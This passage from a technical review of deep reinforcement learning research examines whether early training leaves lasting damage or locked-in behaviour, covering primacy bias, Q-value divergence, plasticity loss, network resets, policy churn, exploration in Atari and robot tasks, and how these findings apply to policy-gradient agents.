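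Recovery from soft divergence is similarly weak evidence against lock-in. It shows that value estimates can move a long way and come back, but not that the network ends up the same as if they had never moved. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that settings with unrealistic values usually had lower scores, but those settings differed in other ways too. A better test would copy an agent before its values explode, prevent the explosion in one copy, let the other explode and recover, and then compare how well the two learn from identical new data. Bu and colleagues could not observe such a recovery because they stopped each run when it failed. They do note that earlier work identified diverging values as the cause of some failures that had been blamed on overfitting early data, which would make the instability part of the lasting damage.

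## Lasting damage from early training

Training a deep reinforcement learning agent too hard on its first experiences can impair its learning for the rest of the run. This is the main experimental evidence against premise 3, the claim that instability is incompatible with lasting effects of early training. Researchers disagree about how the damage arises. One well-supported explanation is that runaway Q-values cause it. If so, early training has a lasting effect through instability.

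### The primacy bias

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, began with an extreme case. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run using SAC, which normally makes one update per step of experience. The agent instead collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them, and then continued as usual. After almost a million further transitions, it had still not recovered.

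Nobody would train an agent this way in practice, so the researchers also tried a more realistic setting with nine updates per step. This agent performed poorly too. They then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with the same settings and fresh network weights. The new agent's returns rose quickly and approached the best possible on the task.

The failing agent had useful experience in its buffer but could not learn from it, so its problem was impaired learning rather than a data trap, in which an agent lacks the experience it needs to improve. The new agent also gathered its own data, so its final score was not due entirely to the old buffer. Both agents made nine updates per step, but this harmed only the one that started with an almost empty buffer.

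Nikishin and colleagues found a similar failure in DrQ, an agent that learns to control simulated robots from images. In a task that rewarded the agent only when it succeeded in swinging up a pole, one run made no progress, although about 2% of the trajectories in its buffer reached the goal.

Replay also gives early experience more weight than later experience. Suppose an agent keeps every transition and makes one update per step on a batch of 256, drawn uniformly. By step 1,000,000, it will have drawn a transition from step 1,000 about 1,770 times on average, and one from step 500,000 about 180 times.

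### What resets repair

As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues propose reinitializing some or all of the network's layers at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. This raised average scores for all three agents they tested, which it could not have done if the trained weights were purely an asset. The table gives interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results, with 95% confidence intervals.

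| Agent | Tasks | Layers reset | Steps between resets | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 (0.36–0.39) | 0.478 (0.46–0.51) |
| SAC | simulated robots | all | 200,000 | 501 (389–609) | 656 (549–753) |
| DrQ | simulated robots, from images | last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 (475–662) | 762 (704–815) |

The evidence is weaker for SAC, where the intervals overlap. SPR matters most for the argument from churn because it is a value-based agent built on Rainbow, which is based on DQN.

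Resets helped most when agents made many updates per step. Resets more than doubled SAC's performance at 32 updates per step and improved SPR's by over 40% at four. They made little difference in a task where SAC already succeeded consistently.

An agent's performance collapses after a reset but can recover within a few thousand steps because the replay buffer is intact. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful. Resets also helped when the new weights were generated from the original random seed, so the benefit did not come from replacing an unlucky starting network.

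Resets show that training leaves something harmful in the weights, but not that the harm comes from the first experiences, because the researchers reset the networks throughout training. The priming experiment does show that early experience causes harm, but only under conditions that no practical agent would meet.

### Divergence instead of overfitting

Nikishin and colleagues blame the damage on overfitting to the agent's first experiences. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, accept that the damage occurs but dispute this explanation. (This is a separate study from the 2026 work on behavior consistency, which Hussing also led.)

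A repeat of the priming experiment used SAC on a task in which a simulated finger has to spin an object. The agent collected 1,000 random transitions, then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them before normal training resumed. Many runs took longer to start learning after longer priming, but learning was still possible with enough time and new data. This does not strictly contradict the earlier result, since the task was different and the agent started with ten times as many transitions.

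During priming, the Q-values started at a reasonable level and then grew enormously, even for states and actions in the buffer. This is the main argument against overfitting as the explanation for the damage, because an overfitted network should be accurate on its training data, and these networks were badly wrong on theirs.

In the explanation that Hussing and colleagues propose, the policy network first chooses an action that the buffer doesn't contain. The value network has no data on this action and may overestimate its value. Bootstrapping then puts the overestimate into a training target, which raises other estimates, and the optimizer amplifies the growth.

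They tested parts of this account separately. When they penalized the policy during priming for choosing actions unlike those in the buffer, the Q-values still grew, but much less. They also replaced the Adam optimizer during priming. Adam combines momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps, with a rescaling of each step by the recent size of the gradients. The divergence almost disappeared with momentum alone, but was even larger with rescaling alone than with Adam. The networks in this test used a smoother type of unit than usual. With standard ReLU units, removing the rescaling made the policy network diverge instead.

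After priming, some agents had to unlearn their inflated values before they could make progress. In others, the values crashed from very high to very low, and the network's features lost much of their effective dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. Some of these networks recovered when they received new data, and others stayed stuck. Hussing and colleagues suggest that this failure to recover may explain why the agent in the original experiment never did.

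Their remedy is to normalize the features that enter the value network's last layer. If φ is the list of features and w the weights of that layer, the estimate becomes

Q = w · φ / ‖φ‖

where ‖φ‖ is the length of φ. The normalized features always have length 1, so Q can never exceed the length of w, however large the numbers in the earlier layers become. An agent with this change started learning immediately after 100,000 priming updates. Its average Q-value was also about right, at roughly a tenth of the total reward per episode. (With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns 1 per step for 1,000 steps should have Q-values near 100 for most of the episode.)

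This is strong evidence that many updates on little data do not by themselves cause lasting damage. It does not quite refute the overfitting explanation, because normalization could also have changed how closely the network fitted the early data.

The timing of divergence is another problem for the idea of a primacy bias. In five SAC runs on a humanoid running task, with 32 updates per step and no priming, Q-values diverged at arbitrary points in training, not only near the beginning. Hussing and colleagues conjecture that divergence depends on how well the data cover the possible states and actions, rather than on how much experience the agent has. Early data usually cover little, but an agent can also run into poorly covered situations later.

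### What normalization leaves unrepaired

On a set of 15 control tasks, the normalized agent with 8 updates per step scored about as well on average as a standard agent with resets and 32 updates per step. So agents can often avoid the damage without erasing what they have learned. But normalization did not remove every problem:

- The normalized agent did slightly worse with 32 updates per step than with 8. Resetting only its policy network recovered a meaningful part of the loss, which suggests that the policy network has problems of its own.
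- Resetting the value networks too brought some additional benefit. With 32 updates per step, normalization and full resets together gave the best mean and interquartile mean of all the agents compared.
- In a task where a one-legged robot has to hop, resets alone beat normalization. SAC uses the lower of two value estimates to prevent overestimation, and the researchers suspect that this made it too pessimistic to explore. With a single value network, the normalized agent no longer got stuck and did better than the agent with resets, but in some other tasks a single value network made learning unstable.

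Resets also have limits. On a set of difficult simulated-dog tasks, SAC with resets did no better than a random policy, while the normalized agent performed very well with just one update per step. A reset helps only if the agent has already gathered data worth relearning from. Hussing and colleagues conclude from these results that fitting early data quickly and correctly is crucial in complex environments. They therefore also consider the early phase important, although they reject overfitting as the main explanation.

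Premise 3 fails on either explanation. If overfitting causes the damage, early training has a lasting effect whether or not the values are stable. If divergence causes it, early instability can hold back learning long afterwards. Nikishin and colleagues also observed diverged values in DrQ that had not returned to normal after hundreds of thousands of steps, whereas van Hasselt and colleagues saw soft divergence quickly correct itself in many Atari runs.

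### Plasticity loss and noise

Research on the primacy bias is part of a larger body of work on plasticity. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) surveys this work and defines plasticity loss as the final error of a previously trained network minus that of a freshly initialized one, after both are trained on the same new task. A positive difference means that the earlier training has made the network worse at learning.

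According to the survey, researchers first blamed failures at high update rates on overfitting to early samples, and more recently on early plasticity loss. The emphasis has changed, but the survey defines plasticity loss as impaired learning, so the term describes the problem without explaining its cause. Klein and colleagues also doubt that frequent updates are the root of the problem. They think frequent updates amplify it, since DoubleDQN loses plasticity even at ordinary update rates in games such as Phoenix and Space Invaders.

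The overfitting explanation still has some support from outside reinforcement learning. The survey describes experiments that trained image classifiers first on a small part of a dataset and later on all of it. The early training damaged later learning and generalization, and the damage persisted after the networks had access to the complete data. Runaway values cannot explain this damage, because a classifier has no Q-values and does not bootstrap.

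Divergence may also cause plasticity loss. The survey reports a hypothesis that training a network to predict large numbers damages its plasticity even when the data never change, partly because the network encodes the size of the targets in its weights. If so, inflated Q-values would give an agent wrong estimates now and make it slower to correct them later.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate the two problems by measuring both in the same runs. They trained SAC for a million steps on three simulated robot tasks and added random noise to the agent's observations or actions. They compared standard SAC with versions that used layer normalization, resets every 200,000 steps, or both. Noise is a useful test because random errors should average out if the agent weights all its samples equally, but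 errors in the early samples will distort what it learns if it relies on them too heavily.

To measure plasticity, they gave the value network a small artificial task at intervals during training. For each input, the target was the network's current output plus a random offset between −1 and 1. The network then trained on these targets for a fixed number of steps, and its plasticity was the share of the error it had removed:

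plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before

A value near 1 means the network can still adjust its outputs freely, and a value near 0 means it hardly can. Because the targets start from the network's own outputs, the initial error is about the same for every network. The researchers also tracked the highest Q-value in the training batches to detect divergence.

In the two harder tasks, under strong observation noise and with four updates per step, plasticity fell most sharply at the start of training. Agents that were reset lost some plasticity again after each reset, but less each time. After a later reset, the new network trains on a large, varied buffer, whereas the original network started with an almost empty one. The pattern is therefore consistent with training on a small buffer causing the damage, though it doesn't show whether overfitting or divergence is responsible.

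The Q-values did differ between the two tasks. In the four-legged running task, standard SAC's Q-values exploded under strong noise and training did not recover. In the humanoid walking task, there was no comparable explosion, but many agents still failed under strong noise after only a mild loss of plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that unstable values cause catastrophic failures and that noise makes these failures more likely, whereas plasticity loss and overfitting alone tend to reduce performance gradually.

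The advantage of resets over standard SAC grew with the amount of observation noise, as one would expect if early noisy samples distort learning. Resets also helped when actions were noisy, but their advantage did not grow with the noise. Layer normalization mainly kept value estimates from diverging and still allowed some loss of plasticity. Under observation noise, resets alone did better than resets combined with layer normalization, which suggests that divergence was not the whole problem.

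Three tasks with five runs per setting are a small sample, and the link between plasticity and final scores is a correlation. In the easiest task, the more plastic agents instead scored slightly worse, and noise left the networks more plastic on average. Still, the study gives good reason to think early damage can take more than one form.

### Churn and the loss of plasticity

Changing preferences can be a sign that an agent has become less able to learn, which is the opposite of the premise behind the argument from churn. Tang and colleagues found more churn in agents that had lost plasticity. They offer an explanation based on the neural tangent kernel, the table of numbers that determines how far an update on one input changes the outputs for others.

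Suppose a network has learned an old task, and a new task requires its estimate for one state to rise by 1 and its estimate for another to fall by 1. Let the kernel entry linking each state to itself be 1, and let the step size be 0.1 per trained state. The result depends on the entry that links the two states:

| | Linking entry 0 | Linking entry 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the second estimate after one update on the first state only | 0 | 0.09 in the wrong direction |
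| Share of the error left after ten updates on both states | 35% | 90% |

In the second column, the gradients for the two states are strongly correlated, so almost any update that raises one estimate also raises the other. This correlation makes the network churn more and learn more slowly. If the linking entry were 1, every update would change both estimates equally, and the network could never learn to tell the states apart. The kernel's rank, which is the number of independent ways updates can change the outputs, would then be 1 instead of 2.

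Tang and colleagues argue that training on a sequence of tasks lowers the rank of a network's kernel. Gradient descent tends to find simple functions that treat many inputs alike, so the gradients for different inputs become more correlated and the kernel loses rank. When the task changes, the network starts learning with this lower-rank kernel. Its updates then cause more churn, which makes learning less stable and reduces the rank further.

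Churn and learning speed depend mathematically on the same kernel, but this doesn't prove that the kernel's rank must keep falling. For evidence of that decline, the researchers rely on earlier findings and their own measurements in Starpilot, a game from the ProcGen collection. In a standard PPO agent that played five levels one after another, the rank fluctuated but fell overall, while the kernel entries linking different inputs grew sharply.

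Tang and Berseth developed a churn penalty for single tasks, and the C-CHAIN method applies it throughout a sequence of tasks. With PPO, C-CHAIN draws both the training batch and the penalty's second batch from the agent's latest experience, so it doesn't need stored data from earlier tasks or a signal that the task has changed.

The researchers tested it in 24 environments, each a sequence of related tasks or of different games. The table compares it with an agent that keeps its network throughout and one that starts each task with a new network. The agents use PPO except in MinAtar, and the first two rows show total scores across several environments.

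| Benchmark | Same network throughout | New network for each task | C-CHAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym Control (4 environments) | −1,157 | −147 | −221 |
| ProcGen (16 environments) | 55.0 | 70.8 | 101.8 |
| Simulated walker | 305 | 396 | 473 |
| Simulated four-legged robot | 250 | 235 | 315 |
| Simulated dog | 130 | 137 | 174 |
| MinAtar, with DoubleDQN | 22.0 | not reported | 29.5 |

The first two columns of scores are the best evidence here for lasting effects. Agents with a new network did better in 22 of the 23 environments the researchers compared, although in a few the difference was negligible. In CartPole, where each new task added a different fixed offset to the observations, earlier training left the network worse than no training, with an average score of 62 for the old network and 300 for a new network for each task.

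C-CHAIN scored higher than the untreated agent in all 24 environments. It had the best score of all the continually trained agents in 14 of the 16 ProcGen environments, but in only one of the four Gym Control environments. Methods that keep the weights small or close to their starting values often did better in Gym Control. In a test on handwritten digits with changing labels or scrambled pixels, C-CHAIN improved on ordinary training, but not as much as those methods did. The researchers suspect that churn builds up more in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning.

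Tang and colleagues tested whether this penalty helps only by shrinking steps that were too large, which is also a possible explanation for the original penalty's benefit. They split this penalty's gradient into a part along PPO's own gradient, which speeds up or slows down the normal update, and a part at right angles to it. In the two games they used, each part helped on its own, but the part at right angles helped more. Smaller steps therefore cannot explain most of the benefit, at least in those games.

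Whether churn itself causes the damage is harder to tell. C-CHAIN reduces churn partly by making the gradients less correlated, and correlated gradients would slow learning even if churn were harmless. Most of the evidence also comes from PPO. The only test with a value-based agent was on MinAtar, and it did not include a comparison with a new network.

*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) provides further evidence that value-based agents lose plasticity. DQN and Rainbow can lose the ability to learn when their environment keeps changing, and only a tiny fraction of the units in the affected networks still produced any output. Such a network might churn very little, since few of its weights would receive a gradient.

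Neither high nor low churn therefore shows that an agent can still learn. The correlated network in the example changes its outputs more than the other network but learns less. The Freeway agents that collapsed to a score of zero churned much less than the one that learned to play well. To find out whether early training has impaired an agent, researchers have to give it something new to learn and compare its progress with a fresh network's.

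### Why new data can have little effect

A used network can also learn slowly because old data dominate its training. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, analyze an idealized value-based agent that fits its entire buffer as well as possible after every episode. When episode k arrives, the network is already at the point that best fits the older data, so those data exert no pull. Only the new episode does, and it makes up just 1/k of the buffer:

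initial gradient = (1/k) × gradient from the new episode + effect of changed targets

After 1,000 episodes, the newest episode contributes a thousandth of what it would alone. The second term can also move the network, but it is zero at the last step of an episode because there is no later value to bootstrap from. A newly initialized network does not start at the old best fit, so its first gradients can be much larger, which may be one reason resets help.

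To counteract the effect, Wu and colleagues made the agent draw recent transitions more often than old ones. This improved the performance of Double DQN in three Atari games and of two other agents in simulated robot tasks. In a humanoid running task, the gain over uniform sampling ranged from 17% to 30% and was largest at the highest update rate tested. When the researchers favored old transitions, the agent did worse than with uniform sampling, and its gradients became smaller and sparser.

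The experiment supports the idea that reliance on old data can impair learning, but this damage differs from that in the priming experiments. Plasticity improved mainly in the middle and late stages of training, as the theory predicts, because the problem grows with the size of the buffer. An agent could therefore have this problem even if nothing went wrong early in training.

### Whether early actions survive

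All this evidence concerns how well agents learn. The researchers above measured returns, Q-values, gradients and properties of the networks, but did not compare the actions an agent preferred early in training with those it preferred later. They have shown that early training can prevent improvement, but not that the agents kept doing what they first learned.

Lasting damage from early training is easy to confuse with the retention of early actions. Nikishin and colleagues introduce the primacy bias with a guitarist who learns a passage with bad technique and automatically returns to it after a friend has shown him a better one. This is an example of action retention. In their experiments, however, returns would have been just as low if the agents had replaced their early actions with equally bad ones. An agent with a damaged value network might do that, since errors in its estimates could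 keep changing which action it prefers.

Bjorck and colleagues found that some agents kept pushing their joints to the limit, in one direction or the other, throughout training. This is still the closest finding to agents retaining their early actions.

A similar score before and after a stretch of training is no evidence that the network kept its earlier behavior, so performance is a poor substitute for comparing the behavior directly. After a full reset erased everything in its networks, SAC could return to its previous score within a few thousand steps, and whatever it recovered came from the replay buffer.

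One result hints that something useful survives early training. In the three sequences of simulated robot tasks, agents trained with C-CHAIN scored higher than agents that started each task with a new network. Tang and colleagues attribute this to skills carried over between tasks, such as from standing to walking. If they are right, early behavior can last when researchers suppress churn, and churn may normally help to erase it. That would support the argument from churn, but only on whether agents retain their actions. However, the researchers inferred the transfer from scores, and C-CHAIN may also have improved learning within each task.

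The priming experiment would be a good way to test directly whether agents retain early behavior. Researchers could record the primed agents' preferred actions in a fixed set of states at the end of priming and again after a million steps of normal training. They would also need to train agents without priming for comparison, because some early actions are correct and any trained agent might choose them. If the primed agents' final actions resembled their early ones more closely than the unprimed agents' final actions did, some of the early behavior would have persisted. If the resemblance were no greater and the primed agents' returns were still low, the damage would have lasted even though the early behavior had not.

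## Whether churn frees the agent from its early data

A data trap is a loop in which the agent's policy determines which data it gathers, the data determine its Q-values, and the Q-values determine its policy. In the two-room world, data about going left never change the estimate for "right", so the greedy agent goes left again. According to premise 4, churn keeps breaking this loop.

DoubleDQN's replay buffer holds only the latest million transitions, or 2% of a full Atari run, so the agent overwrites its first experiences early in training. A trapped agent stays trapped even after that data is gone because it keeps producing more of the same kind. Hussing and colleagues use this loop to justify their method for making separately trained agents behave alike. They argue that similar policies gather similar data, which leads to similar updates, so the agents stay similar. By the same reasoning,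 agents that differ early on could stay different.

Churn could break the loop because a change in the greedy action also changes what the agent does next. DoubleDQN updates its network after every four actions, so the greedy action can change many times within an episode. Schaul and colleagues expect churn to produce more consistent exploration than random actions do. After a random step to the right, the next greedy action often takes the agent back. But neighboring states share weights, so an update can make "right" the greedy action in several of them at once, and the agent can then move some distance in a new direction.

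The difference matters most when the reward is far away. Suppose the agent must go right through twenty rooms to reach it, but the greedy action in each room is "left". With two actions and an ε of 0.1, the agent takes twenty random steps to the right in a row about once in 10²⁶ attempts. If one update in a thousand switched all the rooms to "right" together for long enough, the agent would reach the reward about once every thousand updates. If the rooms switched independently, churn would be almost as unlikely to get it there as random actions. So churn's value for exploration depends on how strongly changes in neighboring states are correlated, which a churn rate does not measure.

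### Exploration without random actions

Schaul and colleagues tested whether churn helps DoubleDQN explore on 15 Atari games, with three runs per setting. In the standard agent, the share of random actions falls from 100% to 1% over the first 2% of training and then stays there. The researchers removed the remaining random actions, let the target network choose actions instead of the online network, or did both. The target network changes once every 7,500 updates, or about every 33 minutes of play. An agent that uses it to choose actions still learns at the normal rate, but churn has little effect on its behavior.

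| Random actions after the first 2% of training | Network that chooses the actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | online | standard performance |
| none | online | good performance in many games |
| 1% | target | lower performance in some games |
| none | target | collapse in most games |

Random actions evidently contributed less to exploration than most people assumed. The collapse in the last row makes sense because the Atari games in this test are nearly deterministic. The only randomness outside the agent is a wait of up to 30 moves at the start of each episode, so a fixed greedy policy can produce at most 31 different episodes.

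Acting with an older network also delays the use of what the agent has just learned, which could lower scores for reasons unrelated to exploration. Schaul and colleagues point out that the delay is at most 120,000 frames in a run of 200 million. That is too short to explain a collapse in scores, at least if the only effect of the delay is that the agent improves slightly later.

They then gave the agent a separate network just for acting and varied how often it copied the online network. Copying about every 1,000 updates preserved most of the benefit, though some games gained from more frequent copies. At that rate, a full replay buffer contains data from about 250 different policies, compared with about 250,000 for the standard agent and about 33 for an agent that acts with the target network. Exploration in these games therefore seems to require hundreds of policies, and most of DoubleDQN's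 churn seems unnecessary for it. An agent that copies every 1,000 updates keeps each policy for about four and a half minutes of play, so most of the benefit probably comes from using different policies in different stretches of play, not from changing policy every few moves.

Results with Advantage Learning, which widens action gaps and reduces churn, support the same conclusion. On five games where the agent took no random actions after the initial phase, it scored higher than ordinary double Q-learning despite churning less.

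These results only partly support premise 4, because the agents never had narrow early data to escape from. The first 2% of training is 4 million frames, exactly enough to fill the buffer with experience from the phase of heavy random exploration. The agents had overwritten all of that experience by 8 million frames, so churn must have helped keep the later data varied. But it is easier to keep data varied than to escape from narrow data.

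R2D2 did worse than DoubleDQN without random actions. Its exploration appeared to suffer in about half of the 15 games, despite its high churn. Schaul and colleagues suspect that this was partly because R2D2 had no initial phase of random exploration, and partly because it makes far fewer updates than DoubleDQN and so goes through far fewer different networks in a run.

### Alternatives that churn rarely tries

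Churn probably favors actions that the agent already rates almost as highly as the best one. Suppose an agent has three actions in a state:

- Action A has an estimated value of 10.00 and is usually greedy.
- Action B has an estimated value of 9.98.
- Action C has an estimated value of 4.00 because of bad luck early in training, but its correct value is 15.

If the differences between the estimates fluctuate from update to update with a standard deviation of 0.05, B comes out ahead of A after about a third of the updates. For C to overtake A, the fluctuation would have to be 120 standard deviations, which will never happen. Epsilon-greedy exploration with an ε of 0.01 picks C at random about once in 300 visits, or about 33 times in 10,000. In this state, churn leads the agent to try B, which hardly matters, but only random actions lead it to try C, the alternative that matters.

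The preference for highly rated actions can also be an advantage. In a game where one wrong move is fatal, frequent random actions make long episodes almost impossible, while an agent that varies only among these actions can survive long enough to see later parts of the game.

The example is too pessimistic in assuming that the estimate for C stays near 4. If the agent never tries C, it has no data to hold the estimate there, and updates for other actions can push it up or down through the shared weights. If the estimate drifts above 10, the agent will try C and discover its real value. If it drifts downward, nothing corrects it. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes this asymmetry. An agent corrects overestimates by acting on them, but it needs some other form of exploration to correct underestimates.

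For that reason, it is hard to say in general how errors in the values affect exploration. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) discusses a policy improvement method that favors actions less when their high values may be errors. The method could reduce exploration, because the agent would try fewer overrated actions, or increase it, because uncertain actions with low estimates would be at less of a disadvantage.

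A trap may also weaken churn, leaving it weakest in some of the agents that would benefit most from it. The size of an unintended change depends on the errors in the training batch. An agent that repeatedly sees the same few outcomes may learn to predict them almost perfectly, and then its updates have little effect on other estimates. This could be why the collapsed Freeway runs churned so little and why churn in Pong seemed to decay without random actions.

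Games that are hard to explore would be the natural place to look for a benefit from churn, but Schaul and colleagues preferred games in which DoubleDQN already does reasonably well. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) note in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* that large-scale agents, including R2D2, perform poorly in games such as Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge. An agent may need a very large number of episodes in these games before it produces any experience worth learning from.

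Kapturowski and colleagues' agent, MEME, beat the human baseline in all 57 Atari games within 390 million frames, but Private Eye, Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge were among the last in which it did so. MEME receives an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and trains 16 policies that weight this reward differently, so it doesn't depend on churn to beat the baseline. These results don't measure churn in the hard games, but whatever churn R2D2 has there is evidently not enough to beat the baseline.

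*Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares agents on DeepSea, a grid designed to be hard to explore. The agents received only exploration bonuses and no reward from the environment. Versions based on PPO visited many more states than value-based versions with the same bonuses, possibly because PPO's softmax policy sometimes takes non-greedy actions at random. Even the PPO versions did not cover the whole grid. The comparison is weak evidence about churn because the agents used a linear function with a separate input for each state, so an update in one state could not affect others as it does in a deep network.

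### Why an agent needs its own data

Completely separating an agent's behavior from its training data would not improve learning. Ostrovski and colleagues trained pairs of DoubleDQN agents on identical batches in the same order. The two networks started from different random weights, and only one, the active agent, played the game to gather data. The passive agent usually failed to learn properly from the same data that worked for the active agent. They call this the tandem effect and found it across the 57 Atari games, with the R2D2 agent, and in simpler environments.

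After 100 million steps, the active and passive agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. Churn and ties between equally good actions must account for some of this disagreement, but they cannot explain the passive agents' low scores. Two agents with the same early experience can end up with very different policies, so data constrain an agent less than a simple account of lock-in suggests.

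The passive agent failed because it could not test its own mistakes. If it overrated an action that the active agent seldom took, the shared data contained little to correct the error. When Ostrovski and colleagues gave it the active agent's training targets, it stopped overestimating but still failed in all but the easiest games, so bootstrapping had amplified the errors but was not their main cause. The performance gap shrank greatly when 10% to 20% of the data came from the passive agent's own play, and it disappeared when half did. This fits the finding by Nikishin and colleagues that a new agent could learn from a failing agent's buffer, since the new agent was also adding its own experience.

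Schaul and colleagues suggest that churn may help with this kind of correction. An agent can correct an overrated action only by trying it, and frequent changes in the greedy action mean that it tries more such actions. But churn may also create many of the errors the agent then has to correct. Schaul and colleagues think it partly explains why agents collapse when they learn from a frozen copy's data. In that setting, the churn continues but the agent cannot test the results.

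This makes the four-way Atari experiment harder to interpret. An agent that acts with its target network spends 7,500 updates at a time learning from data that its latest network did not generate. Without random actions, those data are also very narrow. Some of the agents may therefore have collapsed because they could not correct their errors, rather than because they failed to discover better strategies. Ostrovski and colleagues found that the passive agent did relatively better when the active one took more random actions, which would explain why 1% of random actions was often enough to prevent a collapse.

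In the Four Rooms experiment from *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, changing values led a PPO agent into a trap. The agent starts in the top-left room and has to reach a goal in the bottom-right room, but its moves sometimes fail. The best policy usually takes the upper route, but continues through the bottom-left room if the agent drifts in there.

By about round 50 of training, the value network overestimated the states along the left wall. By round 60, the policy had learned to avoid the bottom-left room, and the agent later forgot how to act there. After the collapse, it recovered by staying away from that room. At the end of training, the agent still tried to return to the upper rooms even when the lower route was better.

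The second agent, which waited for its estimates to settle, still changed its acting policy in every round. It held only a separate target policy constant, keeping the first one for 30 rounds. This agent also overestimated parts of the bottom-left room, but less widely, and it corrected the errors by continuing to go there.

This result comes from one small environment and one kind of agent, but it is enough to refute premise 4 as a general rule. Changes in the values can push an agent away from the data it needs as well as towards it. Both agents here changed their behavior all the time, and the outcome depended on whether the agent kept visiting the states where its estimates were wrong.

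### Whether less churn means worse exploration

Suppressing churn has raised scores in several studies. In Tang and Berseth's MinAtar experiments, for example, DoubleDQN scored higher when they penalized churn. If churn were an important source of exploration, suppressing it should often lower scores instead. Tang and Berseth describe the effect of churn on exploration as poorly understood.

Kapturowski and colleagues reduced the effects of churn in MEME by adding a second output to the network, a policy that learns to imitate the greedy choices. This policy learns over many updates, so it averages out brief changes in which action is greedy. MEME uses it both to act and to compute training targets. The researchers wanted to keep churn from making the targets noisier and shortening the usable stretches of stored experience.

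They tested the change on eight games, with three runs for each version. The smoother policy made training more stable and sped it up in some games. In some others, it made the agent less likely to get stuck in a local optimum, a strategy that small changes cannot improve although a better one exists. Churn is supposed to free an agent from such traps. However, MEME still had its exploration reward and occasional random actions, so it could lose some variety from churn and still explore. The test also changed the training targets, and better targets may account for much of the gain.

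The two sides can be reconciled. Schaul and colleagues found that exploration needs only a small fraction of DoubleDQN's churn, so a method that removes much of the rest can make learning more stable without narrowing the data much. Tang and Berseth also got higher scores in most tasks when they penalized churn in agents that learned from a fixed dataset. Those agents gather no data, so reducing churn could not hurt their exploration, and the gains must have come from better learning.

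Too much stability also appears to hurt exploration. When Kapturowski and colleagues trained MEME on a mixture of new and replayed data, it became more stable overall but did worse at Pitfall! and other harder exploration games. They also kept a running average of the network's weights, which scored better than the latest weights in almost every game. They used the average only to evaluate the agent and gathered data with the latest network, because that network produced more varied experience.

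Schaul and colleagues would like to replace churn with an explicit mechanism that produces the same consistent exploration, so that researchers could adjust exploration and learning separately. They also speculate, without evidence, that churn became common because researchers unknowingly selected for it by discarding agents that explored too little.

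## Policy-gradient agents and language models

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the probabilities of actions directly, making an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. The usual reinforcement learning methods for language models belong to the same family. According to premise 5, what holds for DQN also holds for agents and language models trained this way, but they lack at least one important cause of DQN's churn.

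### Taking the maximum or adjusting probabilities

In the earlier example, an update on another state changed the scores of two actions from 10.00 and 9.98 to 10.02 and 10.03. The greedy action switched, so W, the share of probability that moves, was 1. A softmax policy with a temperature of 1 would have moved less than 1% of the probability. With two actions and that temperature, W is at most a quarter of the change in the difference between the scores.

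If the scores had started at 5 and 0, the same changes would have moved only about 0.02% of the probability. Small updates therefore change a greedy policy completely in a few states and not at all in the rest, but they change a softmax policy slightly in nearly all states. Either pattern can produce an average churn of 1%.

The protection disappears if someone runs a policy-gradient agent greedily, always taking the most probable action. Researchers often test language models this way.

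A separate policy network can also preserve effects of earlier value estimates that the value network has since revised. Tang and Berseth tested this indirectly with IQL, an agent that learns from a fixed dataset and whose value networks do not depend on its policy. IQL normally trains all its networks together. In a variant, the value networks trained for a million steps first, then were frozen while the policy trained for a million steps. This variant did worse than standard IQL in five of six maze tasks, and in the two versions of the largest maze its scores fell from 42.0 to 17.5 and from 30.3 to 5.8. Both agents trained their value networks in the same way, so the difference must come from the values used to train the policy along the way. The experiment doesn't show whether the earliest values mattered or only the variety of later ones. DQN could not show this effect, because its greedy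 policy depends only on its current Q-values.

### Measurements in actor-critic agents

An actor-critic agent trains a policy network (the actor) with the help of a value network (the critic). Schaul and colleagues thought such agents might churn much less than DQN, because their action probabilities change smoothly and many of them penalize large policy changes. In a preliminary experiment, they trained IMPALA, an actor-critic agent, on a few Atari games with five runs each. They measured how much probability moved between actions and how often the most probable action changed. The change was comparable to that in their other Atari agents, but they plotted it without stating an average rate.

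IMPALA's churn fell to zero by the end of training, but only because the researchers gradually reduced the learning rate to zero. Tang and Berseth observed the same pattern in PPO and gave the same explanation. When an agent's policy settles late in training, it may therefore be because the training schedule stopped the policy from changing, not because the agent developed firm preferences.

PPO tries to limit how far its policy moves between rounds of data collection. The agent gathers a batch of experience and then makes many updates on it. For each action in the batch, it computes the ratio

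r = current probability / probability when the agent gathered the data

Let r be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. Clipping with a limit of 0.2 removes the incentive to make an action more likely once r exceeds 1.2, if the action did better than expected. If it did worse, clipping removes the incentive to make it less likely once r drops below 0.8. For example, if an action that did better than expected started with a probability of 0.5, the incentive to raise it ends at 0.6.

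Clipping applies only to the samples the agent is currently training on. In Tang and Berseth's experiments, PPO collected 2,048 transitions and made ten passes over them in 32 small batches, or 320 updates. Each update used only 64 transitions, but it could change the policy on the other 97% through the shared weights. If earlier training has raised an action's probability ratio r to 1.2, and an update on other states makes that action another 10% more likely, r becomes 1.32. Clipping then keeps that action's sample from raising r further, but doesn't bring r back down. PPO doesn't compute a ratio for states outside the 2,048 transitions.

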